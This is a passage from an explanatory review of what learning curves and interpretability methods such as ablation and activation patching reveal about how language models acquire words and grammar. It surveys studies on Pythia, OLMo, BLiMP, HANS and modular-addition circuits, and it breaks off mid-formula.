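# What learning curves can and cannot show about how language models learn

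## What are the two ways of studying how a language model learns?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It learns to do this through training, in which a program makes a long series of small adjustments to the network's parameters (millions or billions of numbers). Nobody writes the resulting skills in by hand, so researchers have to investigate how they develop, which they do in two ways. In a behavioural study, the researcher uses only the model's inputs and outputs, testing it on chosen sentences and recording what it gets right. In a mechanistic study, the researcher intervenes on the model's internal parts to find which parts and steps produce a behaviour.

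### Training, checkpoints and learning curves

A language model learns by predicting each next token in its training text, so the text itself provides the correct answers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of open models used in much of this research. Their training program, for example, cuts the text into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Tokens 1 to 2,048 are the input and tokens 2 to 2,049 are the targets, so at each position the model predicts the next token from all the tokens up to that point. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With logarithms to base 2, this is the surprisal, in bits. A token given probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one given probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The program averages the penalty over 1,024 sequences, works out which way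 each parameter should move to lower the average, and moves them all slightly. Each such step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and a Pythia model trains for 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens.

A checkpoint is a copy of all the model's parameters at one moment during training. It is a complete working model that anyone with the file can run on new text. To draw a learning curve, a researcher runs the same test on every checkpoint and plots the scores against training steps or tokens.

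A study of a language model can be behavioural, examining its outputs, or mechanistic, examining its internals. Either kind can look at only the finished model or follow it through training. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested the grammar of trained networks from their outputs. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, plotted accuracy on multiple-choice tests across checkpoints. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, analysed the internals of a single finished model, GPT-2 small, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did similar work across many checkpoints. So a behavioural study need not follow training, and most mechanistic studies don't. Whether learning curves reveal mechanisms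 is therefore a question about how outputs relate to internals, and both kinds of study can use the same checkpoints.

Some work falls between the two. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict parts of speech and other linguistic properties from the model's internal values at each checkpoint. A probe examines these values without changing them, and, as Tigges and colleagues object, it can pick up information that the model never uses. This is why the definition of a mechanistic study requires intervention.

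### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2, Pythia and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts off the residual stream at that position, a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. If $x$ is the stream that enters a layer's attention stage, and $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the attention heads of that layer, then the stream that leaves it is

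$$x + h_1(x) + \dots + h_n(x).$$

Each part only adds to the total, so a researcher can isolate one part's contribution, remove or replace it, and run the later layers on the new total.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In the notation that Wang and colleagues adapt from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a "QK" matrix determines how strongly the head attends to each position, and a separate "OV" matrix determines what it writes into the stream. Each layer also has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes every position separately. Each of its units, called neurons, computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. Neurons far outnumber heads. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026),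 Pythia-1b has 16 layers with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons each, which makes 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. When one compares only two candidates, $a$ and $b$, the sum cancels:

$$\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(b) = \ln \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

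This is the logit difference, where $a$ is the right answer and $b$ the wrong one. Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and each increase of 0.69 doubles the odds in favour of the right answer.

### Two running tasks

The first task is subject-verb agreement. After "The key to the cabinet", the verb must be "is" and not "are", because it agrees with "key". In 2016, Linzen and colleagues used agreement as an early test of whether neural networks learn grammatical structure. Their networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and they made far more errors when they were trained only to predict the next word. Tigges and colleagues chose the task partly because even small transformers can now do it.

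The choice of sentence matters because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would pass on "The key to the cabinet is", where both nouns are singular, but fail on "The keys to the cabinet are". Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, here the number of the subject. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* generates its main test set this way, with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb in every sentence.

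The second task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues built many such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gave some probability to words other than the two names. Even a purely behavioural score depends a good deal on what the researcher counts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task, probably because it counts an answer as right only if the name is more probable than every other token.

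### Ablation and activation patching

Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's answer to a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. The circuit's 26 attention heads work mainly in three steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. The evidence for this account comes from two main kinds of intervention.

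In ablation, a researcher replaces a component's output with an uninformative value and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The crudest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual average, so Wang and colleagues preferred the mean. They averaged each head's output over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in the name slots, which preserves the grammar but removes the information needed for the task. For example, a head that normally passes on "the name here is Mary" then passes on something like "there is a name here".

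Ablating all three name-mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by just 5%, because other heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, did so instead. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component did nothing in the intact model.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value with the one that the model computes on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs, which look like this for the IOI example:

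1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with its stored value from the clean run.

If the third run shifts towards "Mary", that head carries information about which name is the right one. The usual measure is

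$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference, Mary minus John, throughout. Suppose it is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and that patching a head brings it to −2.1. The head then scores 1.4/7, or 0.2: on its own it restores a fifth of the behaviour.

One can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Restoring a behaviour shows that a component is sufficient in that setting, while breaking the behaviour shows that the component is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one helps, but breaking one changes little. If the behaviour needs both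 heads, restoring one has no effect, but breaking either stops the behaviour.

Patching also detects only the parts of the model that behave differently on the two prompts. Both John-and-Mary sentences are in English and contain two names, one of them repeated, so patching misses the parts that handle those shared features. A sweep over single heads can also miss parts that do respond to the difference between the prompts. With this swap of names and the logit difference as the score, Zhang and Nanda detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Finding a whole circuit requires additional methods, and repeating the search at many checkpoints requires methods that use less compute.

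### Where the checkpoints come from

Most developers of open models release only the final parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) points out that the final parameters alone cannot support many kinds of research into model behaviour. Studying training, whether by plotting scores or tracing circuits, also requires copies of the model saved during training, so the field depends on a few suites whose developers published them.

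Pythia is the standard set of models for studying training through saved checkpoints. It has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the original data and the other on a copy without near-duplicates. Within a version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so a difference between sizes cannot come from the data. Each model has 154 checkpoints, which cover the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Researchers can also recover the exact text used at each training step.

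The checkpoints are close together at the very start of training but far apart soon after. Van der Wal and colleagues find that Pythia models begin to give non-random answers around step 1,000, near the point (about 2.5 billion tokens) where earlier researchers saw induction heads form. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever token followed it. Pythia models reach 2.5 billion tokens at about step 1,200, between two checkpoints a thousand steps apart. What looks like a jump between two such checkpoints on a curve may well have been a gradual climb.

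In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each model used a new random seed, which set its initial parameters and the composition of its batches. The 45 runs contribute about 7,000 checkpoints. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two outlier runs, both at 410 million parameters and both with sudden spikes in training loss. Models agreed much less on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5 between a new run and the original run of the same size. Two models can have nearly the same learning curve and still differ on many of the questions, which is a reason to distrust conclusions from a single run.

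The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are larger and newer. The first release, *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published checkpoints and data for every stage of training at 7 and 32 billion parameters, including the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step. Training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, which helps explain why nobody offers ten seeds at that size. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) combines several suites, using about twenty checkpoints per model from Pythia, two generations of OLMo and a third open project, LLM360.

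### The case for studying training, and the claim about behaviour

In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a finished model is a snapshot of a training process, and that asking why it gave some output is less informative than asking why it developed the tendency to do so. They measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Their best example concerns neurons that respond to only one class of input. These neurons once seemed a promising basis for explaining how networks work. Later work found that they harm performance, and then that they are left over from early training, which studying the final network alone would not have revealed.

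The paper also responds to the objection that engineering works well enough without theory, and that safety problems need fixes now. It answers that such fixes are often necessary but brittle, and that a theory of training would supplement them. This answer is reasonable, but the theory is so far mostly a promise. (Biderman also led the Pythia project and is a co-author of both PolyPythias and the study by Tigges and colleagues, so she has a stake in the programme.) The argument supports following a model through training, but it does not show that researchers must look inside the model. Scaling laws, the success that the paper cites most often, forecast a model's final loss from its size and computing budget, and they are based entirely on measured outputs.

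The reason to study a model's internals is that its outputs can rule out some mechanisms but cannot identify the one it uses, even with a score at every checkpoint. After a short review of work on learning curves, Tigges and colleagues go further and write that "behavioral studies alone cannot inform us about model internals". Read literally, this is too strong. If a model reliably chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", its behaviour alone shows that it is not relying only on the nearest noun. Tigges and colleagues also use behavioural evidence themselves. They begin their analysis with learning curves for all four of their tasks, on the grounds that one cannot understand how a model does a task without first understanding its behaviour on it.

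## What do learning curves show about words and grammar?

To draw a finding from learning curves, researchers have to reduce them to something they can compare, such as the training step at which a word counts as learned or the order in which two rules of grammar appear. Some of the best-known results about words depend on the choices researchers make in doing this, more than is apparent from the headline numbers.

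### How a word gets an age of acquisition

Psychologists define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of all children say it, based on a standard checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted this definition to language models. They took the 611 checklist words that were single tokens for their models and found up to 512 occurrences of each in text held back from training. At each of about 200 checkpoints, they had the model predict the word at every occurrence and averaged the surprisal. They then fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each word's averages.

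A word counts as learned when its curve has come halfway from chance to the lowest surprisal the model ever reaches for that word. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. An untrained model gives each of them a probability of about 1/50,000, which is a surprisal of $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. If the word's surprisal eventually falls to 3.6 bits, the cutoff is

$$\frac{15.6 + 3.6}{2} = 9.6 \text{ bits},$$

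and the age of acquisition is the base-10 logarithm of the training step at which the curve crosses 9.6. A word that crosses at step 10,000 has an age of 4.

A word can reach the halfway point in surprisal while the model still gives it a very low probability. A surprisal of 3.6 bits means a probability of about 1 in 12, but the halfway cutoff of 9.6 bits means only about 1 in 780. Any word that makes up more than 1 in 780 tokens of the text will therefore count as learned as soon as the model predicts every word at its overall frequency, regardless of context. In one of Chang and Bergen's models, for example, the surprisal of "for" fell from 14.9 bits at chance to a minimum of 4.4, so the cutoff was about 9.7 bits, and "for" is far more common in English than that cutoff requires. For very common words, then, this age of acquisition mostly reflects when the model learned their frequency,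 which may be well before it can tell where they belong.

Chang and Bergen trained two LSTMs, one reading left to right and one in both directions, and two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT (which fills in missing words using the text on both sides). The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 91 to 94% of the variance in when the models learned words, but only about 1% in when children did. The first words all four models learned included "a", "and", "for" and "the", while the children's first words included "baby", "ball", "daddy" and "woof".

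The halfway point is a convention, but the exact cutoff matters fairly little. Chang and Bergen tried cutoffs from 10% to 90% of the way, and almost none of the predictors changed direction. The midpoint of the fitted S-curve would have been a much worse choice. The curve fitted to the word "for" started at a surprisal of more than 156,000 bits, so its midpoint would have placed the word's acquisition less than a billionth of the way through the first training step.

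### From word frequencies to longer sequences

Rare words show the frequency stage most clearly. If a model predicts from token frequencies alone, a token that occurs once in a million has a surprisal of about 20 bits, which is worse than the 15.6 bits from random guessing. A model that is learning frequencies should therefore get worse at predicting rare words before it gets better, and Chang and Bergen observed this with "lollipop".

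To test the idea on more than a few words, Chang and Bergen compared each model's predictions with those of n-gram models, which estimate probabilities by counting short sequences in the training text. A unigram model uses only a token's overall frequency, a bigram model also uses the token just before it, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. In all four architectures, the predictions first moved towards those of the unigram model and then away from them. They kept moving towards the bigram model's predictions for a while longer before moving away from those too. A bigram stage is easy to understand in LSTMs, because they read one word at a time. The transformers start with random information about position, so nothing in their design favours the adjacent word, and Chang and Bergen suggest that the stages may come from the prediction task itself.

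Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed the stages further by training five models of GPT-2's smallest size, each with its own seed and data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end. They recorded a separate curve for each of a million tokens in context, rather than averaging over a word's occurrences. The models' similarity to a unigram model peaked at around step 1,000, followed by peaks for 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams, in that order. The text the models generated changed in a similar way. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models mostly wrote coherent sentences.

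Those were small models, and all five had the same design. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended the work to more than 1,400 checkpoints. They covered transformers from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia and PolyPythias, and trained small Mamba (state-space) and RWKV (modern recurrent) models. The n-gram peaks came in the same order in all of them. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from the matched transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlated at 0.93 or higher. However, the Mamba and RWKV runs covered only about 2 billion tokens, so the agreement for those designs applies to early training.

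Michaelov and colleagues then asked how much of a model's behaviour three simple quantities could explain: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words, measured with ready-made word vectors. At each checkpoint, they fitted a linear regression that used these quantities to predict the model's log-probability for each word in a large set of natural sentences. The regressions explained up to 98% of the variance.

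That figure describes only a brief period near the start of training. The fit peaked at 86 to 98%, depending on the model, when frequency had its strongest effect and the models were doing little more than tracking it. The fit then dropped sharply as weight shifted from frequency to the 5-gram probability. It dropped furthest in the largest models, which by then were also beginning to beat the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Still, after the first hundred or so steps, the three quantities always explained at least half of the variance in every model, which is a lot for three numbers that involve no grammar or reasoning. The models also continued to give frequent words more probability than the 5-gram counts would justify.

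### Tokens that a model learns and then loses

The average loss of a language model falls smoothly over training, but its loss on individual tokens often doesn't. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by adding up all the rises in a token's smoothed surprisal curve. The token "lane" had a high forgetting score in a sentence about an app-building tool called "fastlane". The name had appeared earlier in the passage, so the model only had to complete it again.

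Of the million tokens, 269 were among both the 5% most forgotten and the 5% with the lowest final surprisal. Of these, 92% had a sudden rise in surprisal of more than 2.5 bits that the model later reversed. Tokens that were improbable given the previous four tokens were the most likely to have such rises, and this mattered more than how rare the token was overall.

The same tokens had similar peaks and dips in all five runs, although each run shuffled the data differently, so the rises probably weren't caused by unhelpful text the model happened to see just before them. Chang and colleagues conclude that the rises reflect a change, partway through every run, in how the model processes text, and that some things can be learned only after others. The first conclusion seems well supported, but the second is inferred from timing, and they leave open which abilities depend on which. They also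 warn that "forgetting" may be the wrong word in some cases, since a model can give less probability to the token that happened to come next while its predictions overall become more realistic.

The same data revealed a flaw in age of acquisition as a measure. Because the cutoff lies halfway to each token's own minimum surprisal, a token that the model barely learns can appear to be learned very early. Chang and colleagues found 122 tokens with extremely low 5-gram probability and extremely early ages, and 96% of them never improved on chance by more than 5%. An early age is therefore evidence of early learning only if the token's final surprisal is also low.

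### Grammar: a shared order with irregular curves

For grammar, most studies use BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs. It has 67 classes of 1,000 pairs each, covering 12 areas of grammar. One pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Since the model doesn't have to follow instructions or produce any text, the test works even on very early checkpoints.

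In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021), Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues tracked BLiMP scores through training for models that differed in their random starting point, architecture and training data. The models acquired parts of grammar in a similar order, even though they ended at different levels of performance. This result partly justifies studying small models, since an order found in one model is likely to hold in others. A shared order does not show that the earlier abilities are prerequisites for the later ones. Chang and colleagues cite work by Evanson and others in which models shared an order of acquisition but most abilities improved in parallel from the start of training.

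Later work found that progress is not always steady. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) plotted a separate curve for each class, using small Llama-style models they trained themselves and larger Pythia models. Many curves rose quickly and then flattened, as in the usual account. Others were S-shaped, U-shaped or erratic, and on some classes even large models kept giving the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. An average over classes can hide these differences. If accuracy rises from 50 to 80% on one class and falls from 50 to 20% on another, the average stays at 50%.

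Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, counted these outcomes for a model they trained on 100 million words. For each class, they compared the average perplexity (a measure of surprise per word) of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, early and late in training. In 34 classes, the grammatical sentences had lower average perplexity both early and late. The model was wrong early and right late in nine classes, and wrong both times in 24. No class went from right to wrong.

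Their proposed explanation connects grammar with the n-gram stages. In one of the failing classes, the ungrammatical questions begin with common pairs such as "What is" or "What could", while the grammatical ones begin with "What" and a noun, a rarer sequence. A model that has just learned bigrams will favour the wrong sentence, and later training may not correct this. The explanation is plausible for that class, but other failures look like faults in the test. Manna and colleagues report classes in which the two sentences of a pair use quite different verbs, or in which the "ungrammatical" sentence is acceptable on another reading. Their count also includes classes with only a slight gap between the two kinds of sentence. Some of the 24 "errors" are therefore probably not errors of grammar.

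More data does not reliably fix the failures that remain. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) describe a class of test items on reflexive pronouns in unusual positions, such as "It's herself that Anna blamed" against "It's herself that blamed Anna". A small GPT-2 model trained on 100 million tokens scored 37.2%. Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%, no better than guessing. In a longer GPT-2 run, accuracy on this class rose and then fell as training continued.

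Renduchintala and Bhatia changed the training data to test whether the models lacked the ability or only the examples. They chose the nine classes on which their small model did worst and, for one class at a time, replaced 1% of its training text with machine-written documents that included about 3,000 sentences of the relevant type. Scores improved on eight of the nine. The score on the reflexive class rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, and 30 example sentences were enough to raise it to 72.3%. The score on a class about where "only" permits words such as "ever" rose from 20.9% to 69.4%.

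A control with 1% of unrelated machine-written text did not produce these gains, but it shifted a few scores by around ten points, so some of the smaller improvements, of 12 or 13 points, are less certain. One class, which also concerns reflexives, did not improve at all. The added sentences also followed the same templates that define the test classes, which may have made the gains larger than ordinary text would. Still, the two large gains show that the small model could learn the pattern in those classes and had done poorly because it had seen too few examples. The experiment required only control over the training data and a test of the outputs.

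### Word forms early, the meaning of constructions late

Language models learn simple grammatical endings very early in training. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "I love" and compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." as continuations. The full stop rules out continuations such as "I love book clubs". In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms began to rise before 100 million tokens, or roughly step 50, and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens. By the end of training, the models favoured the correct form by a factor of about 30.

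Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also claim that models learn word forms before meanings. Their evidence is that the internal vectors for the test words settled into their final state only after 100 billion tokens. The comparison is shaky because one measure is of the model's outputs and the other is of its internals. A vector can keep changing long after the model has begun to use the word sensibly.

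A better comparison uses model outputs on both sides. In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) built minimal pairs that test whether a model captures the meaning of a grammatical construction. After "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa" than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They tested checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on these pairs and on BLiMP. BLiMP scores reached roughly 80% by about 50 billion tokens and gained only a point or two after that. Scores on the new test began to climb at around 10 billion tokens and were still rising at the end of training. A researcher who had only the BLiMP curve might have concluded that the models finished learning English grammar early in training. Some of the delay may come from the format, since the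 new test requires the model to relate two sentences and BLiMP requires only one.

Oba and Sugawara's design also helps distinguish guessing from crude shortcuts that produce the same average score. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", the model must identify who provided the receipt in one version of the test and who received it in another. A model that always favours the first name gets every item of one version right and every item of the other wrong, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. Oba and Sugawara therefore also tracked the gap between the versions. The gap was small at first, grew during training and then shrank. This behaviour suggests that the models went from guessing to crude shortcuts and then to more accurate judgments.

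### Prediction, repeatability and comparison with children

When a model learns a token depends so much on simple statistics that researchers can predict much of the timing from the text alone. In Chang and colleagues' data, frequency explained 76% of the variance in when a model learned a token in context, and adding five other features of the text raised this to only 78%. The same six features explained only 27% of the variance in forgetting. These results can already help someone decide how long to train a model for medical or legal text, since the model will learn rare technical terms late and its predictions for them are likely to be unstable.

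Testing only the final model is a poor substitute for following a word's learning curve across checkpoints. In Chang and Bergen's study, a word's lowest surprisal correlated with its age of acquisition at 0.88 to 0.92, but most of that correlation came from word frequency, which affects both measures. After they controlled for frequency, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

Learning curves for single tokens are also very similar across seeds. A token's curve in one of the five runs is typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves there. In PolyPythias, models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, probably because the two measures are sensitive to different things. Surprisal varies widely, largely because of token frequency, which is the same for every seed, whereas a multiple-choice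 answer can change because of a tiny difference between two options.

Chang and Bergen designed their study to compare language models with children. A model's outputs are the natural evidence for this comparison, since the record for children also consists of what they say. Language models learn from text alone, so if children show a pattern that the models lack, the statistics of text are probably not enough to explain it. For instance, children learn concrete words earlier than abstract ones, but the models showed no such effect once the study accounted for frequency and the other predictors. The models also learned long words before short ones, the opposite of what children do. Both children and three of the four models were slower to learn words that appear in longer sentences, so that pattern could in principle come from the text.

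The comparison is very rough. The models were trained on 852 million tokens of books and encyclopedia articles, many of them several times, while a child hears about 19 million words in the first four years. The two ages of acquisition also measure different things, because a child has to say the word and a model only has to assign it a moderate probability.

In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) also point out that Chang and Bergen measured surprisal only where a word occurs, so a model that gave "dog" a high probability everywhere would seem to know the word well. They therefore defined nine measures. Some also use contexts where the word does not belong, and some compare the model's probabilities with those of a much larger model. They counted a word as learned when its curve levelled off, because several of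 the measures do not rise or fall steadily.

The age at which a model appears to learn a word depends heavily on the measure used. Most pairs of measures gave ages that were only weakly or even negatively correlated. In models trained on about 600 million words, frequency explained 61% of the variance in age on Chang and Bergen's measure of surprisal, but only 6% when the contexts were ones where the word did not occur. The claim that frequency decides when a model learns a word therefore depends partly on how learning is measured. The difference between models and children was more consistent across measures. None of the nine measures, on any of three training sets, produced a correlation with children's ages stronger than 0.31, and the models trained on speech addressed to children were not the closest to the children's order.

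## Why does a learning curve not identify the mechanism?

Ficarra and colleagues could date the learning of the same words in nine different ways because every score keeps part of a model's behaviour and discards the rest. A score on a test of $N$ items has the general form

$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, and $f_\theta$ is the function the model computes, which maps a text to next-token probabilities. Each $x_i$ is a test item, and $y_i$ is its correct answer. The scoring rule $g$ turns the model's output on one item into a number, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A learning curve plots $S$ at each checkpoint.

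Computing $S$ from $\theta$ loses information in three ways. Different parameters can compute the same function, so knowing the function completely would not reveal the parameters. The test then samples the function at only $N$ inputs, which leaves the model's behaviour on all other text unknown. Finally, the scoring rule and the average reduce $N$ sets of probabilities to one number. Testing more checkpoints does not recover any of this information, because every point on the curve loses it in the same three ways.

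A learning curve underdetermines the mechanism, meaning that several explanations fit the same evidence. The curve rules out some explanations, but more than one mechanism usually remains possible.

### A test that mixes easy and hard items

Two models can get the same score on a subject-verb agreement test by different methods. In a test of 100 sentences, 80 might have nothing between the subject and the verb, as in "The key is", while the other 20 have a noun of the opposite number between them, as in "The key to the cabinets is". A model that always matches the verb to the nearest noun would get the first 80 right and the other 20 wrong. A model that identifies the real subject but gets its number wrong in one of every five sentences of either kind would also get 80 right.

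| Model | 80 items with no distracting noun | 20 items with a distracting noun | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-noun rule | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Unreliable subject-tracker | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The models have the same overall score, although only one has learned anything about subjects. A model could also switch from one method to the other during training while its learning curve stayed at 80%. Reporting scores separately for the two kinds of sentence is enough to tell the models apart without access to their internals.

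Even with this split, the scores do not fully identify the rule a model uses. A model that always matches the verb to the first noun in the sentence would score 100% on both kinds of item, and so would a model that always matches it to the subject. Telling them apart requires a sentence such as "Near the cabinets, the key is", where the first noun is not the subject. Each new type of sentence can rule out another wrong rule, but only if someone has thought of that rule.

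### Two parts that work against each other

Better test items do not always help. Suppose that, in the John-and-Mary task, one part of a model copies the wrong name to the output and another part suppresses it. The logit difference between the right and wrong names is then

$$\text{score} = \text{suppression} - \text{copying}.$$

A model with suppression of strength 1 and copying of strength 2 scores −1, and so does a model with suppression of strength 4 and copying of strength 5. If these strengths are the same on every item and nothing else differs, the two models give the same probabilities throughout the task. They will therefore have the same accuracy, surprisal and logit difference, however the researcher sorts the items.

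Changes in the score are just as ambiguous. A rise from −1 to 0 could come from stronger suppression or weaker copying, and the curve could stay flat while both grow steadily. Ablating the copying part distinguishes the two models, because one model's score becomes +1 and the other's becomes +4. Some real language models contain opposed parts like these. A different task that used only one of the parts might also distinguish the two models, but a researcher would need some reason to suspect that there were two parts before looking for such a task.

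### Equal test scores, unequal generalisation

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) showed how much an ordinary test can miss in real models. The researchers trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small classifier added on top. On held-out sentences from the same source as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of copies gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the items.

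McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which is designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works in ordinary data, but it fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the 100 models, with a mean of 19%. Accuracy ranged from 4% to 76% on another type of item, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" followed by "The doctors saw the manager". Every model scored at least 93% on items where the shortcut gave the right answer.

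Like the nearest-noun model in the toy example, the models at the bottom of the range score almost perfectly where the shortcut works and close to zero where it fails. The 66% at the top of the range is weak evidence that a model understands subjects and objects, because guessing would score 50% on HANS. A score of 0% is much more informative, because only a consistent wrong rule produces it.

The split in behaviour also matches a difference in the parameters. Training tends to leave a model in a basin, a region of parameter space with low loss. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 models by basin and found essentially the same split as on the word-overlap items in HANS. This makes it less likely that the variation on HANS is just noise, but it does not show how either group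 of models reaches its answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Models may also work differently even when all their answers match. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12. Some had ordinary attention, while others had constant attention, which gives both numbers in a sum the same fixed weight. Both designs learned to place the numbers around circles and reached 100% accuracy on sums not seen in training, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two designs used different algorithms.

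The difference is easiest to see with 12 numbers spaced 30° apart around a circle. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two numbers' angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. To add the angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, which attention makes possible.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two points, which requires only addition. All pairs of numbers that sum to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, and the space around each line forms a pair of opposite pizza slices. The network computes the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

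The Pizza algorithm has a weak spot. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 0 and 1 is 0.97 from the centre, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from it. For exact opposites, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre itself, which lies on every line at once. So a network that uses the Pizza algorithm should give the right answer a lower logit when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. With inputs $a$ and $b$, a candidate answer $c$ and an angle $w$ between consecutive numbers, the logits are

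$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

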